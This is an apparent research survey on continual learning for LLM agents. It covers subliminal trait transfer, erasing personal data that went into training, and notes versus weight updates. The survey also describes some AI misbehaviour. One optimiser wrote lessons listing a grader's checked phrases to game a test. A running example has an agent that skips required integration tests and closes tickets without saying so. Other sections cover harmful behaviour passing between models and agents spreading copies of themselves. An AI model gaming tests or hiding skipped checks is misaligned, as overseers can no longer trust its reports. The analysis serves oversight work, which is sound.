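Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the size of the adapter. Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it named them in 1.0% of answers with a rank-2 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on a familiar context. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student's rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

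The effect is still hard to predict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, raised the eight-billion-weight version's preference for the target animal to almost 100%. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, could identify the teacher's trait from data that had no effect on the student. Small changes to the training then produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it. A student's failure to pick up a trait is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean.

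To explain how training on numbers can pass on a preference, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to the model's hidden states. The student learns a similar vector because doing so helps it predict the teacher's numbers, and this vector also changes what it says about animals. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the effect. Transfer also required an optimiser like Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed the signal.

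Hadley and Gultepe emphasise accidental connections inside a particular network. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the numbers carried a real association with the animal, noise should have weakened transfer. Hadley and Gultepe also found a learned steering vector in students whose teachers had been biased with one, but not in students of prompted teachers. This conflicts with the account by Blank and colleagues, though the two groups mostly used different models. Both accounts explain why the teacher and student usually need to be the same model.

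### Whether it applies to an agent's own output

A nightly update meets that condition automatically, because the student begins as a copy of the teacher. It is also likely to use a small adapter and Adam. But if an agent trained on random samples of its own current output, with the same context and no selection, it would have nothing new to learn. Averaged over its own outputs x, the gradient of the log-probability is

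Σ p(x) ∇ln p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. For a trait to transfer, the teacher has to differ from the student in some way, or something has to favour some outputs over others.

Context distillation creates such a difference. Hu and colleagues point out that the experiment with a prompted teacher is a special case of context distillation in which the prompt is unrelated to the tasks. If the coding agent's teacher had Tuesday's note in its context while writing an example about renaming a database column, that example could carry a trace of the false lesson. Nobody seems to have tested this with an agent's notes, and a lesson about one user's tests may be much harder to transfer than a preference for owls.

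Harmful behavior can pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all the training text itself, so filtering the training data can't be relied on alone to prevent it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers on narrow topics, then used them to score the students' own answers to harmless questions. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% when it trained on the teachers' answers. The rate reached only 24.5% when mathematics problems replaced the general questions.

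Askin and colleagues also used transfer to bring harmful students back close to normal, by training them with a well-behaved teacher. The company could try using Monday night's checkpoint as the teacher to remove Tuesday's lesson, but the agent might also lose some of the week's true lessons.

A single score for each answer gives a weaker signal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented syllables or numbers and rewarded them with scores from a judge model that had a hidden bias toward one animal. The judge was usually the student's own base model. The bias transferred to the student in 17 of 48 settings, but the effects were small. A typical effect changed the ratio between the probabilities of two animal names by about 7%, and in several settings the students' answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came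 from a different model family. An agent that grades its own sessions could therefore pass on a bias through the grades, and an unrelated model may be a safer judge.

Over many nights, such a trait could fade or grow. Vo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls, then trained a chain of ten models, each on numbers generated by the one before. The models mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers after the first step and 21.1% after the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth models never mentioned owls, so a test of their answers under that condition would have missed the trait. Their hidden states were still shifted in the direction of the owl-preferring teachers on every question.

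Each of those ten models started again from the original weights, whereas the coding agent continues from the previous night's. Roe and colleagues compared the two arrangements, using text that openly showed the trait. When they trained the model to prefer its latest outputs over the original model's, traits reliably grew if training continued from the latest weights, but mostly persisted or faded if each round restarted from the original weights. The coding agent distils notes and doesn't train on such preferences, so the result may not apply to it, but the risk is a reason to retrain occasionally from the original model using the retained records.

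Those records can be useful even when nobody can read the signal in them. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make a set of retained examples most likely. Their method identified the hidden animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a method in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing some of the examples never did. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can identify subliminal transfer and prevent it without harming task performance. Leave-one-out retraining doesn't require anyone to decode the signal. If the log records which examples the teacher wrote with Tuesday's note in its context, the company can regenerate those examples without the note and retrain.

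### When the record is itself personal data

The saved logs contain the user's conversations and private code, and perhaps customers' names and addresses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can often require a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data can't always be treated as anonymous. Erasing the logs may therefore not be enough if a model has been trained on them.

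Suppose a session from March contains a customer's phone number, and in June the customer asks the company to delete it. If the company erases the session first, the number may still be in the weights, and the company will have lost the easiest way to find the notes and examples that came from the session. It also can't test whether the model still reveals the number without knowing the number. A better order is to identify everything derived from the session, retrain without it, test the new version for the number, and only then erase the session, the derived text and the old checkpoints.

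Handling requests in monthly batches would reduce the cost, because one retraining run can leave out many people's data. The company could also encrypt each person's records with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including backups. Afterwards it could keep a log of session numbers, dates and the updates that used each session, without the content. An auditor could then see that the March session had gone into 90 versions of the agent and that the company had replaced them all. However, even a session number may count as personal data if someone can link it to the customer.

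Erasing records also weakens later audits. If the session with the phone number also contained the user's explanation of when the agent may skip the integration tests, nobody will be able to look up that explanation the next time the agent skips them. The company could write down the rule without the customer's details before erasing the session, but an auditor would then have to trust the company's summary.

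## How much experience should go into weights

If the company had never trained on the March session, it could have met the customer's request by deleting some text. But an agent whose experience is kept out of its weights misses whatever the training would have taught it, and people disagree about how much it misses.

### Legible and bounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is the third post in a 2026 sequence called "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents". It sorts updates along two scales. An update is legible if a person can read what the agent learned, and opaque if not. Updates are bounded if they can move the agent only a limited distance from the version its developer tested before release, and unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from it.

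Text is usually legible and weight changes are usually opaque, but the two scales are separate:

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Text notes added to a frozen model | A long series of weight edits, each with a readable formula |
| Opaque | One small adapter, rebuilt from the original model each time | Nightly training of all the weights, each night starting from the last |

A bound of this kind mainly guarantees that the tested model can be restored by removing the notes or the adapter. While they are loaded, the agent may behave very differently from that model. Agents with frozen weights have become less safe just from reusing their stored experience.

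The post favours legible, bounded updates because a developer loses control of the training data after release. Before release, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. Afterwards, the agent learns from whatever job it has, and that job may reward bad behaviour, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their time. If the agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can check what it kept as well as what it saw. This helps against a malicious user who feeds the agent harmful material in pieces that each look harmless.

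*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a command-line agent's instructions, which grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The new lines included lessons named after individual test tasks, with exact file paths and error messages, and one lesson listed phrases that the grading program checks for. Anyone who reads those lines can tell that the agent was partly memorising the test, but an overseer would have seen only the scores if the same lessons had gone into weights.

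One risk of keeping all of an agent's learning in text files is that the agent could spread its habits, or a copy of itself, by copying the files, without having to steal any weights. The post still treats opaque memories shared between many agents as the bigger risk.

### Notes instead of training

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent writes short notes that stay in its context, plus longer documentation it can look up. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and half of it is reserved for the current task. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, the other half fills up in 50 days. If the agent writes only 1,000 tokens of notes a day in total, that half lasts 500 days. By then a better model may be available to take over the notes and shorten them. The agent gets more intelligent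 only when a new model comes out, but it keeps what it learned on the job. An adapter, by contrast, has to be retrained for every new model.

The post doesn't test this, and its arithmetic leaves out the compute needed to process the notes, which would add half a million tokens to every task by day 50.

Some evidence suggests that notes work. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent with frozen weights 97 tasks involving simulated bank customers. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. It tried every task four times and, after each attempt, wrote down a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". When told only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent that could search the documents but kept no notes. When also given the correct actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often.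 With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

The notes also worked across models. Mistral Large gained 22.4 points from reading Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet gained 6.6 from reading Mistral's.

However, the agent was repeating the same tasks, and each correction contained the right actions for its task, so much of the largest gain may come from recalling answers. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they didn't compare the system with weight training. Still, rules in this form would suit the coding agent. For example, "When a demonstration is minutes away and the user agrees, skip the integration tests" would have been an accurate lesson from Tuesday.

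### Whether a new field needs new weights

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that notes aren't enough for an agent to master a new field. He imagines a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books.

His reason is that a transformer has a limited number of layers. To write one token, it passes its context through a fixed stack of layers, and within that pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A model with none of these ideas in its weights would have to work through all of them again for every token it writes. A human student doesn't have to start over, because weeks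 of study change her brain, so a sentence she couldn't understand in the first week is easy to read in the fourth.

One commenter replied that a reasoning model can get around the limit by writing. A conclusion from the last layer becomes a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. The model could write explanations suited to itself and get better at this through reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the model would again have to understand in one pass.

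So the dispute is about whether any text could make a deep new idea quick enough to read. Nobody in the discussion reported running the experiment. Byrnes also pointed to mathematicians' reports that models hadn't produced useful new concepts, but those reports concern older models, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument gives the coding agent little reason to train every night. The model already knows what integration tests are, and "this user wants them run" is easy to understand. Byrnes also doubts that language models could discover useful new concepts and put them into their own weights by self-distillation. He argues that open-ended learning needs weight changes, but he doesn't think current training methods would be enough.

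Dwarkesh Patel makes a different argument in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, based on where useful experience comes from. AI companies can train a model on a programming task by running thousands of copies of it in a simulator. They can't do that with winning a court case or building a company, where the outcome depends on the real world and may take years. The information a model needs for such work appears mostly while people are using the model. Patel says labs use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that almost none of this work improves the model.

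The usual reply is that a longer context might hold six months of work. Patel doubts this would be enough, because models trained on short contexts can do worse on long ones, and because anything learned in the context would be lost unless it was trained into the weights. Written notes can preserve some of it, as the bank agent's did. His argument is most convincing for lessons that would help many users. Learning those is closer to Cursor's pooled training than to learning one person's preferences.

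### Separate modules for separate jobs

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues want both kinds of learning. In *Position*, their paper on modular memory, an agent has three parts:

- **Core model:** the pretrained network, with general skills such as reasoning and using tools.
- **Working memory:** what the core model is processing now, such as the user's request, retrieved records and its own reasoning so far.
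- **Long-term memory:** facts and past episodes that outlast the session.

During a task, the request enters working memory. The system decides whether to fetch anything from long-term memory, the core model acts, and the system decides what to record. Between tasks, once enough experience has built up, the system replays records from long-term memory and trains the core model on them. It also reorganises the records and may compress or delete those the core model has absorbed.

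The training is meant to teach general skills rather than individual facts, and it happens rarely, which should limit forgetting. For the coding agent, the test database's name would stay in long-term memory, while a better way to diagnose failed builds might reach the core model after several months.

This is a proposal without experiments, and parts of it would make oversight harder. Deleting absorbed episodes saves space but removes the evidence needed to trace or undo a lesson. Dorovatas and colleagues also recommend storing compressed encodings of experience instead of raw records, because they should generalise better. A company could use the same three parts and still keep the original logs, which take up little space.

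Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, put no consolidated knowledge in the weights. Their program reads a log of structured events and groups those with the same skill, object and setting. It counts the successes and failures in each group and writes the result as a row in a database table. For example, if a robot has failed to lift glass cups with a weak grip but succeeded at 25 newtons, the program writes a row that recommends 25 newtons, with a confidence score, the number of attempts and a pointer to the log.

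The robot also has a certificate based on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that defines the robot. The table isn't part of that file, so new knowledge never changes the certificate. A hospital or factory can therefore update the robot's knowledge without certifying the robot again.

Qin and colleagues tested this only on synthetic events. Running the program twice on the same log produced identical tables, and the hash stayed the same. In simulated decisions, a planner that used the table made 79.8% fewer unproductive attempts than one with no memory. The robot grasped one test object successfully 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and the planner didn't attempt anything rated below 50%. If the two objects came up equally often, refusing the harder one would by itself remove 80% of failures, which is about the reduction reported.

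Behaviour can also change while the certificate stays the same. A wrong row would change how the robot grips a cup without changing the hash. The program ignores free text, so it would skip Tuesday's note, but it could still count sessions that ended with a satisfied user and no integration run. The confidence would be low after one such session but might be high after a dozen.

### Text and weights on the same tasks

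Few experiments compare text memory and weight updates on the same agent tasks, and their results are mixed. On Gou and colleagues' software tasks, records in the context beat distillation. In Fallah and colleagues' test with an attacker, training helped a great deal and examples in the context didn't. Text did better when the record held clues to the specific task, while training did better when the agent had to keep up a behaviour under pressure.

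*Route to Remember* has the most detailed comparison, though it tests question answering about users rather than agent tasks. It covers eight simulated users and 1,438 questions, and every row uses Qwen3.5-9B. The token and computing figures are totals for answering the questions, including repeats in later sessions.

| Memory | Correct on new material | Input tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
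| All extracted notes in context | 51.9% | 1.03 billion | 22.5 |
| Search over the notes | 47.8% | 1.7 million | 0.9 |
| Weights, on-policy distillation | 59.9% | 326,000 | 1.0 |
| Weights, checked against the notes | 66.1% | 1.3 million | 1.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored only 36.9%, so the training method mattered more than the choice between text and weights. Search lost much less accuracy with age, and after 80 sessions it led 40.1% to 32.4%. The distilled model's lead over the best text method shrank as the models grew, from 9.4 points with four billion weights to 1.2 with 27 billion, which is a reason to doubt that it would carry over to a frontier model.

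Writing to the weights takes a lot of compute. By the paper's estimate, it saves enough tokens to make up for the extra ones it uses after about 600 questions if the alternative is putting everything in the context, but only after something like 100,000 if the alternative is search. The estimate doesn't include the training run. At 200 lookups a day, the coding agent's single user would need 500 days to reach 100,000. A thousand users making 100 lookups each would get there in a day, so lessons that many people share make up for the extra tokens sooner.

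The last row of the table shows results for a system that combines the two memories. The model first answers from its weights. A program then searches the notes for evidence about that answer and labels it supported, conflicting or unsupported. If the notes don't support the answer, the original model, without its adapter, writes a new one from the notes. The system kept the answer from the weights 38% of the time. The check raised accuracy in five of the six question categories, but lowered it from 76.0% to 66.1% in the category for conflicting memories.

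With such a check, correcting a note would matter again even after training. If the coding agent said that its user doesn't mind skipped tests, the program would detect the conflict with the corrected note and go with the note. But the program checks only answers, so it wouldn't catch an agent that closes a ticket without running the tests and doesn't mention it.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

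The result was the opposite when the model had to learn what had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without losing facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most changes, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1. With self-distillation, that score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A reinforcement learning method learned some of the changes without lowering that score, but it did badly on a third test where the rewards were noisy. GEPA keeps everything in one set of instructions, so a store with separate entries might have kept more of the unchanged facts.

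In the same study, agents carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail. On chains of three tasks, a text playbook raised one agent's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised another's from zero to 40.0%. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the playbook agent had 32 billion weights, while the fine-tuned agent had eight billion and learned from a stronger model's successful sessions.

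*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which may be a better test. It measures whether a system can update old beliefs, combine new facts with what it already knew, and bring up a fact whose relevance is only implied.

### A policy for the coding agent

A company might divide up the coding agent's lessons as follows. The thresholds are invented for illustration, and nobody has tested the policy as a whole.

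| Destination | Lessons | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Text store | Facts that may change, the user's preferences, personal data, and every permission to skip a check | The note says when it applies and links to its session. The user confirms any permission to skip a check. |
| The user's own adapter | Working habits seen in at least ten sessions, such as naming conventions | The agent does better than with notes alone, still runs every required check, and follows a note that contradicts the habit. |
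| Weights shared by all users | General skills seen in at least 100 users' sessions, such as recovering from a failed build | The agent passes the first two adapter tests on many codebases, plus tests of refusals and unrelated abilities. A person approves the release. |

On Tuesday evening, the agent would have to ask whether it may always skip the integration tests or only before a demonstration. The user could answer in a few seconds, and the answer would correct the false note. But if the session still went into training, its rewritten examples would show an agent finishing without the tests. The company therefore also leaves out every session in which the agent skipped a required check, which means somebody has to write the list of required checks. If this rule removes three of the night's 20 sessions, the adapter loses 15% of its possible training material, including some good lessons.

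Keeping most lessons as text means the agent has to process them again each time it uses them. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day and reads 200 notes of 50 tokens each at every step processes 10 million tokens of notes a day. Retrieving only five notes per step cuts that to 250,000, but the search will sometimes miss a note the agent needs.

Training only an adapter can lower accuracy. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

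An adapter doesn't guarantee less forgetting, either. When the model in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) learned 1,000 facts one after another, both LoRA and full fine-tuning badly damaged its other abilities. With a method that changed only a few memory slots, the model learned more and forgot much less. This is a good reason to keep individual facts out of the adapter, and to test the adapter on tasks unrelated to its training data.

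*CoReMem* (2026) includes a test of that kind, using an adapter trained to help a coding agent make better use of its memory. With no memory in context, the adapted agents scored 4.5 and 6.4 percentage points higher than the untrained ones on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software tasks. The skill of using notes well seems particularly well suited to an adapter, since the notes themselves can stay readable.

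Once a week, the company would build a new adapter from the original model, using every approved example. That keeps the agent one training run away from a model the company has tested, and the company can remove a lesson by leaving its examples out of the next build. But the agent may have to wait up to a week to learn a new habit, and each rebuild takes longer than the last. If training on 400 examples takes an hour and the company approves 100 a week, the rebuild after a year covers 5,200 examples and takes 13 hours, compared with 15 minutes for training on the new ones alone.

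The rule for shared weights prevents the most learning. A trick that helps with one unusual codebase will never appear in 100 users' sessions, however useful it is, and even a common skill may wait months for approval. The company accepts the delay because a bad lesson in the shared weights affects everyone, and rolling it back also removes every other user's improvements. A bad adapter affects only one user and can be unloaded the same day.
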